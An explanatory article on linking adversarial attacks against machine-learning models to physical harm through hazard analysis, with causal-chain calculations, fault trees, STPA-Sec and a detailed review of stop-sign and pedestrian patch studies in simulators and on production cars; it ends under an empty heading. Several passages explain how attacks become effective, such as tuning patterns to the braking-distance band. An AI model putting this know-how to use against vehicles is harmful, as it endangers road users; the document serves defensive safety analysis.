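# Tracing attacks on machine-learning models to physical harm in hazard analysis

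## Where attack catalogues stop and what a hazard analysis needs

Machine-learning models are programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing out rule by rule. Many now run in systems that can injure people, such as cars, insulin pumps, chemical plants and drones. An adversarial attack deliberately manipulates a model's inputs, training data or surroundings to make it behave wrongly. For example, an attacker might stick a printed pattern on an object so that an image model mislabels it.

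Security teams use threat catalogues, which are structured public lists of attack techniques. Safety engineers carry out hazard analysis, working out before a machine goes into service how it could hurt somebody and what would prevent that. A threat catalogue mostly records model-level effects, meaning what an attack does to the model's output, such as a missed detection in one video frame. A hazard analyst needs the system-level effect, which is what the whole machine then does, such as a car crossing a stop line, and the injury or damage that follows. Whether a wrong output leads to injury depends on other software, motors, brakes, people who may step in, and chance.

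### How far the catalogues go

The US non-profit MITRE publishes one of the main lists, *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. It sorts attackers' techniques under sixteen tactics, or aims, from Reconnaissance to Impact. In version 2026.07, the effects of manipulated inputs "range from misclassification, to missed detections, to maximizing energy consumption". All of these effects happen inside the model or on the computer that runs it.

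A reader looking for an attack's consequences would turn to the Impact tactic, which MITRE defines as an adversary trying to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy your AI systems and data". This definition describes harm to the AI system. Under Impact, the *Denial of AI Service* entry describes a flood of requests that degrades a service or shuts it down. The entry ends there, whether the service recommends films or monitors a boiler. The entry for another technique, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, ends with analysts wasting time on false detections.

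One Impact technique, External Harms, does cover adversaries who use their access to a system to further their goals "by causing harms external to that system". MITRE names the organisation, its users and the general public as possible victims. The five sub-techniques are Financial Harm, Reputational Harm, Societal Harm, User Harm and AI Intellectual Property Theft. A hazard analyst would turn first to User Harm, which MITRE describes in one sentence. User harms "may encompass a variety of harm types including financial and reputational", and they fall on individual victims rather than the organisation. That wording could include physical injury, since "including" does not close the list, but the entry gives no example of it. For Societal Harm, MITRE's example is the exposure of children to vulgar content. None of the five entries mentions bodily injury or a wrecked machine.

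When ATLAS includes the physical world, it treats it as a route to the model. MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* covers an adversary who tampers with the place where a system collects its data. MITRE's *Evade AI Model* goes slightly beyond the model and mentions a "downstream task" that depends on it, with malware scanning and biometric login as the examples.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) instead groups attacks in its AI 100-2 taxonomy by the property that the attacker wants to violate. For predictive models, which classify or forecast, the attacker's objectives are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. An integrity violation forces the system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce the predictions that the adversary wants. For generative models NIST adds misuse, which co-author Apostol Vassilev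 defines as deliberately circumventing the restrictions that an owner has placed on a system's use. The introduction mentions altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, but the taxonomy does not classify attacks by their physical consequences, so an attack that makes a system miss a pedestrian is an integrity violation, as is one that makes a filter miss a spam email.

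ATT&CK for ICS, MITRE's catalogue for industrial control systems (the computers that run pumps, furnaces and power grids), is quite different. Its Impact tactic extends to the control systems, their data "and their surrounding environment", and includes twelve techniques. The description of one, Loss of Protection, includes the phrase "hazards to personnel". In another, Loss of Safety, an adversary disables the functions that should keep a process safe when conditions turn dangerous. MITRE adds that many such conditions develop too quickly for a human operator to react. Its example is Triton, malware that can reprogram a plant's safety system to let an unsafe state persist.

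MITRE's *Damage to Property* (2020) cites real attacks. An intruder in the Maroochy water system in Australia altered pumping-station data, and 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and rivers. A student in Lodz, Poland, replayed tram signals with a remote control and reportedly derailed four trams. Even this catalogue has no technique specifically for injury, and the people hurt in the tram attack are listed under damage to property.

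ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy have good reason to stop where they do. The same image model can sort parcels or steer a truck, and a general list is written without knowing which. NIST declines to recommend how much risk is acceptable for this reason, calling the question "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". Security teams also use a catalogue to detect and block what attackers do, and a consequence gives them little to detect. MITRE acknowledges that Damage to Property and two similar ICS techniques are not necessarily detectable in themselves, and its *Detection of Loss of Safety* (2025) states that no standard detection method exists. NIST also leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, as well as ordinary cyberattacks on the computers around the model. Those limits are sensible for a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, but a path to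 an injury will often include such flaws.

Physical harm is easier to cover in ATT&CK for ICS than in a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning models, because a control system always has a physical process attached, and that process shows roughly what can burst or spill. When MITRE released ATT&CK for ICS, the engineer Otis Alexander said the aim was to mitigate "catastrophic failures that affect property or human life".

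### From the attacker's action to the injury

Hazard analysts give a few ordinary words narrow meanings. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. For example, a truck rolling too fast to stop is a hazard, and it causes harm if someone is in its path. A barrier is anything that can stop a sequence of events from ending in harm, such as an alarm, a dose limit or a person. A safety function is meant to bring a system to a safe state or keep it there, as an emergency shutdown does. Every working safety function is a barrier, but many barriers, such as a colleague who happens to look up, were not designed for that purpose.

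The causal chain is the ordered series of steps from the attacker's action to the harm, along with the conditions under which each step leads to the next. In an invented example, a driverless truck moves pallets through a warehouse. A camera model reports whether the aisle ahead is clear, and a tracking program compares each report with earlier frames. A motion controller drives or brakes, and a supervisor at a screen can press a remote stop. An attacker hangs up a printed pattern that makes the model report that the aisle is clear, whatever is in it.

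| Link | In the warehouse | What could break the chain here |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's action | Someone hangs the pattern in an aisle | Locked doors, a cleaner who takes it down |
| Sensed input | The camera captures the pattern clearly enough | Distance, glare, motion blur |
| Model output | The model reports an empty aisle | Training against such patterns |
| Downstream software | The tracker accepts the report | Memory of earlier frames, a second sensor |
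| Actuator or operator | The controller drives on and the supervisor does not intervene | The remote stop |
| Physical state | The truck moves too fast to stop in the visible stretch | A low speed limit |
| Person exposed | Somebody stands in that stretch | Marked walkways, a horn |
| Harm | The truck hits and injures the person | A soft bumper, a person who jumps aside |

ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy cover the top three rows thoroughly, but the hazard appears in the sixth. An attack can therefore do everything a catalogue describes without hurting anyone. In simulations of an altered stop sign, an attack that succeeded on the model failed on the car.

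Analysts can put numbers on the chain. Call the attack A and the seven events in the rows below it E₁ to E₇. Then

P(harm | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A, E₁) × … × P(E₇ | A, E₁, …, E₆)

where the bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one step given the attack and all the steps before it. Suppose that on any one pass the camera captures the pattern with probability 0.5, the model then reports an empty aisle with probability 0.8, and the tracker accepts that with probability 0.25. Suppose the controller drives on without anyone intervening with probability 0.6, the truck is going too fast to stop with probability 0.5, somebody is there with probability 0.1, and the collision injures that person with probability 0.5. The product is 0.0015, or three injuries in 2,000 passes. A paper about the pattern would report the 0.8.

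Halving any one factor halves the result, so a lower speed limit may help as much as a more robust model, and it usually costs less. But the small final number is only as reliable as its assumptions, and several of them tend to fail together.

Each factor has to be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose half of all passes happen in dim light. The tracker accepts the false report in half of the dim passes and in none of the bright ones, while the supervisor misses the problem every time in dim light and one time in five in bright light. The averages are still 0.25 for the tracker and 0.6 for the supervisor. But the tracker fails only in dim light, where the supervisor always fails too, so the correct fifth-row factor is 1 and the result rises to 0.0025. Measuring the tracker and supervisor separately and multiplying their averages would give a result two fifths too low.

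Unlike a component failure, an attacker can also wait for shift change. If the attacker picks an hour when the chance of somebody standing in the aisle is 0.8 instead of 0.1, the original 0.0015 becomes 0.012.

The figure of 0.0015 is the chance of injury in one pass, but a pattern on a wall stays there for later passes. Over 1,000 passes, if each is independent and nobody notices anything odd, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰⁰⁰, about 78%. Test results are often given per video frame rather than per pass.

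Finally, the expression covers only one route to harm. The same attacker could use a pattern that makes the model detect people who are not there, so that the truck brakes hard and a pallet slides onto a bystander. The analyst has to add the probability of this separate chain, minus any overlap with the first. The expression also assumes that someone has attacked, so it does not include the probability of an attack.

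### Working forwards from a cause

An analyst can trace the chain from either end. Failure modes and effects analysis, the oldest forward method in common use, starts with the components. Engineers list the ways each component can fail, note the effect of each failure on neighbouring components and on the whole machine, and rate how severe, how likely and how easy to detect it is. For the camera model, one line of the worksheet would read "reports an empty aisle when someone is there". The method does not require engineers to ask whether the failure was accidental or deliberate.

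Security analysts have their own forward method, the attack path, which follows an intruder from one foothold to the next. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, extended MulVAL, a program that generates graphs of these paths, to cover machine learning. They found the existing tool too coarse because it ignored what an application does. It treated tampering with a model's training data like tampering with any other file, even though an attacker who alters that data can influence decisions well beyond the computer that stores it. They listed fifteen assets in a working machine-learning system and eleven kinds of access that an attacker might have, including control over what a sensor captures. Their definition of impact addresses what follows an attack with the sentence "Security impact may lead to operational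 impact."

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, tried to attach consequences to a whole list of attacks and rank them. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire with one attacker in mind. For each attack, the program multiplies scores for the conditions the attack needs, such as the ability to alter training data, and rescales the product to a feasibility score from 0 to 1. It then looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published research, separately for digital and physical versions, and multiplies each success rate by the feasibility score to get a likelihood. It combines the two likelihoods and multiplies the result by an impact score and by ten.

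Suppose the physical version of an attack has a feasibility of 0.5 and a published success rate of 0.6, and the digital version has a feasibility of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.9. Multiplying feasibility by success rate gives likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.09. The chance that at least one version works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.91, or 0.363. With an impact of 0.8, the attack scores 2.9 out of 10.

The 0.8 is the weak spot because it comes from the owner's answer to questions such as how severe an attack would be if it made the model give incorrect outputs for a specific input. That answer has to account for everything in rows four to eight of the table. An owner who has already done a hazard analysis can answer well, but other owners will guess. FRAME comes closest to a causal chain when it has a language model write a scenario for each of the five top-ranked attacks.

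The success rates are also uncertain. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract them from the literature, and when they checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. In their data, digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field, so using a digital rate for a printed pattern on a wall will probably overstate the danger. Their six test applications include an email security system and the scoring of customer feedback, where a wrong output rarely injures anybody. FRAME seems a reasonable way for the owners of such systems to decide what to fix first.

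Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, argue that the traditional security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability is too narrow and too centred on assets. They list more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories, including bodily injury and failures of transport and water supply. These give an analyst good labels for the last row of the table, but the taxonomy doesn't cover how an attack leads to those harms.

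### Working backwards from a loss

In backward methods, the analyst starts with the injury and works out what would have to be true for it to happen. A fault tree puts the unwanted event at the top and splits it into causes, joined by AND where all of them must occur and by OR where one is enough. The warehouse truck injures someone if a person is in its path AND it fails to stop. It fails to stop if the brakes fail OR no brake command arrives. No brake command arrives if the model reports an empty aisle AND the tracker accepts this AND the supervisor does nothing.

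Reading down the branches of the tree gives the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the injury. The two here are a person plus failed brakes, and a person plus all three lapses in detection. The tree shows that the printed pattern affects only one event in the longer combination.

A fault tree works less well when nothing has broken. The truck's controller can process a false report exactly as designed and drive the truck into somebody. Nancy Leveson at MIT developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for accidents of this kind. It treats them as failures of control, in which somebody or something gave a command that was wrong in the circumstances. William Young and Leveson then extended the method to deliberate attacks as STPA-Sec, which has four steps.

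1. Name the losses, then the hazards behind them. For the truck, the losses are injury to a person and damage to goods. One hazard is "the truck moves while a person is inside its stopping distance". Turned round, the hazard gives a constraint that the design must enforce: the truck must not move while a person is inside that distance.
2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who commands what, and what information comes back. Fleet software sends routes to the controller, the controller commands the motor and brakes, and the camera model and tracker report the state of the aisle. The supervisor watches a screen and can stop the truck.
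3. Find the unsafe control actions. The analyst takes each command and asks how it could create a hazard by being absent, present, mistimed, or too long or too short.
4. Write the scenarios. For each unsafe control action the analyst asks what could bring it about, and in STPA-Sec that includes what an attacker could do on purpose.

The third step is the most mechanical. For the command "brake" it gives something like this.

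| Way of going wrong | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller does not brake with a person inside the stopping distance |
| Given | The controller brakes hard with a tall load, and a pallet falls on a bystander |
| Mistimed | The controller brakes, but only after the person is inside the stopping distance |
| Held too short or too long | The controller releases the brakes while the person is still there, or leaves the truck standing across a fire exit |

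In the fourth step, the printed pattern is one scenario for the withheld brake command. In another, an intruder on the network replays old video of an empty aisle. In a third, staff tired of false stops have made the detector less sensitive, so a weak pattern is enough. In the last, the controller sends the command but a flooded network never delivers it. Only the scenarios with a pattern belong to adversarial machine learning, and a team that began from ATLAS might well have stopped there. A laser scanner at ankle height with its own cable to the brakes would deal with all four, even if nobody ever finds a defence against the pattern.

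This ordering also addresses the criticism that AI red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) lacks a connection to real-world harm. But STPA-Sec produces no probabilities, so it cannot rank the replayed video against the printed pattern, and its scenarios are limited by what the analysts can imagine. A catalogue helps with the second problem by listing attacks that people have already tried. Only a test can show whether the pattern really blanks out the aisle from eight metres away, under warehouse lamps, with the truck moving.

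## An altered stop sign and a simulated car's brakes

Researchers who attack cars' vision systems have worked on stop signs more than any other object. They print a pattern on a sign so that an object detector, the model that finds and labels things in a camera image, misses it. They usually report the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) also tested whether a car with such a detector would drive over the stop line.

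Few studies test whether an attack on a model makes the whole vehicle fail. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with 9,748 search results and ended with 21 papers on attacks that caused such a failure.

### From a filmed sign to a simulated car

To test the whole car, Wang and colleagues put the detector inside what they call a system model, which has three parts. The first is the driving software around the detector, including the feedback through which each movement of the car changes the next camera image (a test that includes this feedback is called closed-loop). The second is the vehicle, especially how hard it can brake and where its camera sits. The third is the scenario, meaning the speed limit, the position of the sign beside the lane and the event that counts as a success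 for the attacker. In the warehouse example, these parts would fill the rows for downstream software, actuators and physical state.

The researchers chose five attack-detector pairs from three published attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) and four common detectors. None of the attacks came with source code, so they rebuilt RP₂ and FTE and printed sign images that SIB's inventors had shared. Their version of RP₂ fooled the detector 61.0% of the time in a setting where RP₂'s inventors had reported about 63.5%.

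They put the printed signs beside a real road on sunny days and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They divided the approach into nine bands, most of them 5 m long, ran at least 400 frames from each band through the detector, and recorded how often it found the sign.

These detection rates were then used in a simulator called SVL, which always has the true position of its stop sign. At each frame, the program passed this position to the car as a detection with the probability measured on the road for that distance, and otherwise dropped it. A tracker, like the one in the warehouse truck, received the remaining detections. A planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, then determined the car's motion. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed from varying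 starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

### Why the car kept stopping

| Detector | Attack | Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP₂ | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

The explanation begins with the brakes. A car that brakes with constant deceleration *a* from speed *v* needs the distance

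d = v² / (2a)

Wang and colleagues put the braking distance at about 15 m for 30 mph and 20 m for 35 mph. The formula gives both figures with a deceleration of 6.0 m/s², the higher of the two values they use. At 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s, the distance is 13.4² / 12 = 15.0 m, and at 25 mph it is 10.4 m. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, it can't stop before the line, so hiding the sign there achieves nothing. Hiding it also achieves nothing at distances where the detector would miss an unaltered sign, so the attack has to work between those two ranges.

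The published attacks were weak between 15 and 20 m, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake. In that range, YOLOv3 detected a clean sign in every frame and the SIB sign in 90.4% of them.

The few misses were harmless because the tracker was still tracking the sign when the car reached its braking point. With Apollo's settings, a tracker accepts an object after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row. At 20 frames a second, a car at 30 mph crosses a 5 m band in seven or eight frames. If the detector misses 9.6% of frames independently, the chance of missing any given six in a row is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million.

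The highest success rate in the table, 71.2%, is the least informative. YOLOv2 missed the altered sign in practically every frame beyond 20 m, but it missed a clean sign there too. Averaging the clean-sign figures over the same nine bands gives a success rate of 66.4% with no attack. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The pattern hid the sign only within 10 m, which is too late to matter at any of the three speeds.

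Ten runs is also a small sample. Even if the true violation rate were 26%, all ten runs would be free of violations about one time in twenty.

### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues concluded that earlier attacks were designed for the wrong distances. Those attacks used patterns prepared for near and far views alike, but a car approaching at a steady speed sees a small, distant sign in most of its frames, and close up it can no longer stop. Their new design, SysAdv, weights each distance as it occurs in a real approach and leaves out distances at which braking would be too late. It can be added to existing attacks.

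| Detector and attack | Frames missed, before → after | Violations at 25 mph | at 30 mph | at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP₂ | 71.2% → 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 53.3% → 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 41.0% → 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

Over the six filled cells, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. The 10% figure needed a further adjustment to the pattern. The share of missed frames is a poor predictor of violations. The original RP₂ attack hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 71.2% of frames but never made the car cross the line, while the redesigned FTE attack hid it from YOLOv3 in 70.4% of frames and made the car cross in every run at 30 mph. The difference was in the band from 15 to 20 m, where the YOLOv3 miss rate rose from 12.7% to 94.0%.

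Lower speed also helped, because at 25 mph the car can still stop from 10.4 m away, and the redesigned patterns for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 were much weaker between 10 and 15 m than farther out.

Wang and colleagues included only cases in which the car always stopped at a clean sign, so it evidently did not always stop at the speeds where cells are blank. Their first results, however, list no violations for clean signs at any speed. The zeros for YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and for YOLOv3 at 35 mph therefore deserve little weight.

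An analyst who had seen only the first table might have crossed the stop sign off the worksheet, although the hazard of a car entering a junction without stopping remained. The zeros meant that five particular patterns had failed against one tracker in a car that braked hard. The record would stay useful for longer if it stated what would defeat the barrier. With Apollo's tracker at 35 mph, the car runs the sign if it never gets four detections in a row before the 20 m mark. That condition also covers missed detections caused by mud, a low sun or patterns not yet invented.

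Even the original FTE pattern sometimes made the car run the sign when it braked more gently. Wang and colleagues tested the pattern on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², which stretches the braking distance to 36 m. The car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. At 6.0 m/s² it always stopped. The formula alone predicts even more violations at 3.4 m/s², so a single stopping distance is too crude for that case. Across six combinations of tracker and braking force, the car ran the sign in an average of 18% of runs with the original pattern and about 98% with the redesigned one.

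### What the simulation assumed

The program dropped each frame at random and independently of the last. On a road, misses come in clusters, because the light and viewing angle change slowly. If a detector finds the sign in 60% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing six given frames in a row is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. If instead glare hides the sign throughout 40% of approaches and never in the others, the detector still finds it in 60% of frames on average, but the tracker loses it in 40% of approaches. Assuming independent misses probably made the original attacks look weaker than they are. At the very high miss rates of SysAdv, the same assumption could make the attack look stronger than it is, since clustered detections would more often give the tracker its four good frames.

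The detection rates came from one phone camera in good weather, and all the driving took place in one simulator. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real vehicles. They leave commercial systems to future work, noting that these may keep a sign in memory longer than the trackers they tested. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites their result as a central reason for testing attacks on physical self-driving hardware.

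The simulated car had no driver. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) adds safety barriers to a closed-loop simulation of OpenPilot, including automatic emergency braking and a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. At 30 mph a car covers 33.5 m in that time, more than twice its braking distance. A driver who waits to see whether the car slows by itself would be too late to stop at the line, but might still avoid another car.

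The stop-sign runs also ended at the line, with no cross traffic. A car that stops half a metre over the line and a car that crosses the junction at 35 mph both count as violations, though neither has hit anyone. The runs therefore lack the last two links of the causal chain, a person exposed and the harm. Carmakers cover these links by rating exposure and severity, and the simulation does not provide either rating.

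One experiment in the study did produce collisions. Wang and colleagues simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a published pattern that hides people from detectors, and the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average. With the redesigned pattern, the rate was about 82%. Their statement that earlier attacks had no system-level effect therefore holds only for stop signs. The results include no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the attack may not have caused some of these collisions.

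### Closed-loop tests since then

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also tested SysAdv, in *AdROD*. They printed a SysAdv sign, put it on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m. The pattern had no effect on an undefended detector until the camera was 12 m away. The detector then missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, in all frames between 8 and 4 m, and in 46% closer than that. Wang and colleagues filmed nearly the reverse, with the pattern working best at a distance. A car at 40 km/h that brakes at 6.0 m/s² needs 10.3 m to stop, so on the *AdROD* figures it would have had time to detect the sign and stop.

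In the simulator, however, the undefended car ran the stop sign, and did so more often at higher speeds. Wu and colleagues placed the pattern in a scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, instead of replaying the rates measured on the road. Their car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of its stops when the pattern's brightness was partly matched to the surroundings, and more than 10% when the brightness was fully matched. The violations come from a second experiment by different people, so the road test and the simulation don't form a single chain of evidence.

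They also tested a defence that checks each frame with several randomly varied copies of the detector. When it ran continuously, it prevented every missed stop. Another version uses less computation because it switches on only after a tracked sign vanishes. It missed an occasional stop at 40 km/h because the fast approach left too few frames to establish a track.

Studies differ in what they count as a failure and in how they set up their tests, so their failure rates should not be pooled. Wu and colleagues separate missed stops from marginal ones, where the car halts on the line or just past it. *RACF* (2026) counts late braking as a failure even if the car eventually stops. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the simulated car travels at 85 km/h and brakes once it detects the sign with enough confidence. It drove past the altered sign, but such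 a simple setup at that speed gives a car little chance to recover from missed frames.

Distance and duration also explain the results when the attacker wants a car to brake for a stop sign that isn't there. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the new attack stopped the simulated car more often than an older one, mainly because it worked from as far as 30 m rather than about 15 m. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, put the pattern on pedestrians' clothes. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two standing still. When two walked along with the slow-moving car and so stayed in its view, it came to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

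Other parts of a car can override a fooled model. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs, or agents, from a public CARLA competition without changing their code. Patterns meant to stop the car worked on all three, though conditions favoured the attacker, who had full access to the model and whose simulated pattern did not respond to light and shade. Patterns meant to steer the car out of its lane all failed at first. The model's predicted direction changed, but the steering command did not, because a rule compared the prediction with the GPS route and replaced it. With the rules switched off, the attack succeeded on one agent, TCP, but still failed on another, NEAT, probably because of the controller that turns the planned path into steering. Wong and colleagues calculated that the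 GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

End-to-end driving models turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands without a separate detector and tracker, so the six-miss rule has no direct equivalent for them. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the whole camera image of two such agents on one 1,130 m route with dense traffic. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.8 for running a stop sign. Blurring every frame cut the score of one agent, Transfuser, from 100 to 0.13. Blurring every eleventh frame, about two a second, cut it to 36, which matches two collisions with vehicles on a completed route. For Interfuser, an agent with a built-in safety controller,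 the same sparse blur lowered the score only from 74 to 70.

Some other results are odd. Electromagnetic interference sometimes raised Interfuser's score to 100, because without an attack Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Severe interference in every fourth frame did not lower Transfuser's score, but the same interference in every eleventh frame brought it down to 21.6. The tests used only one route, so chance probably accounts for much of this. The sparse-blur result is a good reason to doubt that a few bad frames are always harmless, but it gives little indication of how often such attacks would work.

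*Off the Rails* (2026) tests a printed pattern against four end-to-end planners on recorded drives. On one drive, the collision rates of two planners, including DiffusionDrive, rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, which would fit a rise from two collisions to four in a dozen scenes. A random texture scored a 100% attack success rate against another planner without changing its collision rate, so the success rate is again a poor guide to harm. Results on recorded drives can also fail to carry over to closed-loop tests, as *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows with ordinary dangerous traffic instead of altered objects. One kind of extra training gave DiffusionDrive its best collision rate on replayed scenes, but in a closed loop the retrained planner crashed in 38.8% of runs, compared with 37.5% before the training.

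## Traffic-sign attacks tested on cars on sale

The simulated cars that kept stopping at altered signs ran open-source driving software, while cars on sale run closed software that may work differently. Ningfei Wang, the first author of the stop-sign simulations, later led a team that drove four production models past altered signs and presented the results at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025. UC Irvine (2025), where Wang did the work, called the study the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands.

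Other researchers had already reported fooling single cars. For example, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. Wang's team pointed out that earlier studies had tried each attack on a commercial car only once.

### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four they used or which result belongs to which car. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs. One car recognised both, so the four cars gave five pairs of car and sign.

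The attacks were again RP₂, SIB and FTE. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each pattern against a model of their own, hoping it would also fool the unknown model in the car (a transfer attack). They did this separately with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two design models and five pairs give 30 combinations.

The researchers drove each combination three times on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, at the structure's 5 mph speed limit. Each run began about 50 m from the sign. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the correct sign when the driver needed it. Stop signs had to appear before the car reached them, but speed limits only had to appear as the car passed the sign, because the cars did not display them earlier. With unaltered signs, the dashboard was correct every time.

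| Car | Sign | Combinations tried | Combinations that hid the sign | Kept a vanished sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, RP₂ designed against Faster R-CNN and SIB designed against YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%. The attacks' inventors had reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP₂, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. FTE had no effect on any of the four cars, although its inventors had used it successfully on a commercial vehicle.

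The 51.6% is an average of published rates for patterns moved to another model, while the 6.67% is based on what appeared on dashboards, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The team also used its own rebuilt versions of the attacks, some of which performed differently from the originals.

Three runs are also too few to say much about any single combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in sixteen. But 84 failed runs together make it unlikely that many of these patterns work well on these cars.

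The 6.67% would still be the wrong number to put into a causal chain, because it averages over choices that an attacker doesn't have to make at random. Someone who rents car 2 for an afternoon can try all six stop-sign patterns and put up one that works, and for that attacker the measured success rate is three out of three. The low average better fits an attacker who prints one untested pattern and leaves it up for whatever cars pass.

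### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating the low success rate, the team found that most of the cars kept a sign in memory after recognising it. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign ahead for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the spot where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory in every run, while car 1 had lost it in every run, even after 20 seconds.

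In what the team calls spatial memorisation, the system stores the type and position of a recognised sign and clears the entry only when the car has passed that position. An ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most.

The consequences for an attacker are easiest to see by dividing the road before the sign into *n* segments. Take first an attack that hides a real sign. Let hᵢ be the probability that the system fails to recognise the sign anywhere in segment *i*, given that it has also failed in all the segments before. One recognition is enough to put the sign into memory, so the attack has to succeed in every segment:

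P(sign stays hidden) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

Now take a pattern that makes the system report a sign that isn't there. Let aᵢ be the probability that the system recognises the false sign in segment *i*, given that it hasn't done so yet. This attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

With five segments and a success rate of 80% in each, a hiding attack keeps the sign hidden throughout with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A false-sign attack makes the sign appear at least once with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or over 99.9%. Averaging over distances, the usual practice, would give 80% for both. In the team's more extreme example, an attack never works in one segment and always works in the other. Its average is 50%, but a hiding attack would always fail and a false-sign attack would always succeed.

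The example treats the segments as independent. If they all succeed or fail together, as frames can in glare, both attacks succeed 80% of the time. Whatever the dependence, a hiding attack's overall success rate is at most that of its weakest segment, and a false-sign attack's is at least that of its strongest. The 80% also has to be the success rate over a whole segment. A pattern that hides the sign in 80% of individual frames would succeed far less than 33% of the time if one clear frame were enough for the car to store the sign.

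Memorisation can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because car 1 resisted all six patterns without it, and car 2, the only car that any pattern fooled, had it. The two successful patterns must have kept the stop sign hidden from car 2 throughout its approach. In many of the other cases, the pattern may not have transferred to the model in the car, so memorisation would have made no difference.

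### One feature, two hazards

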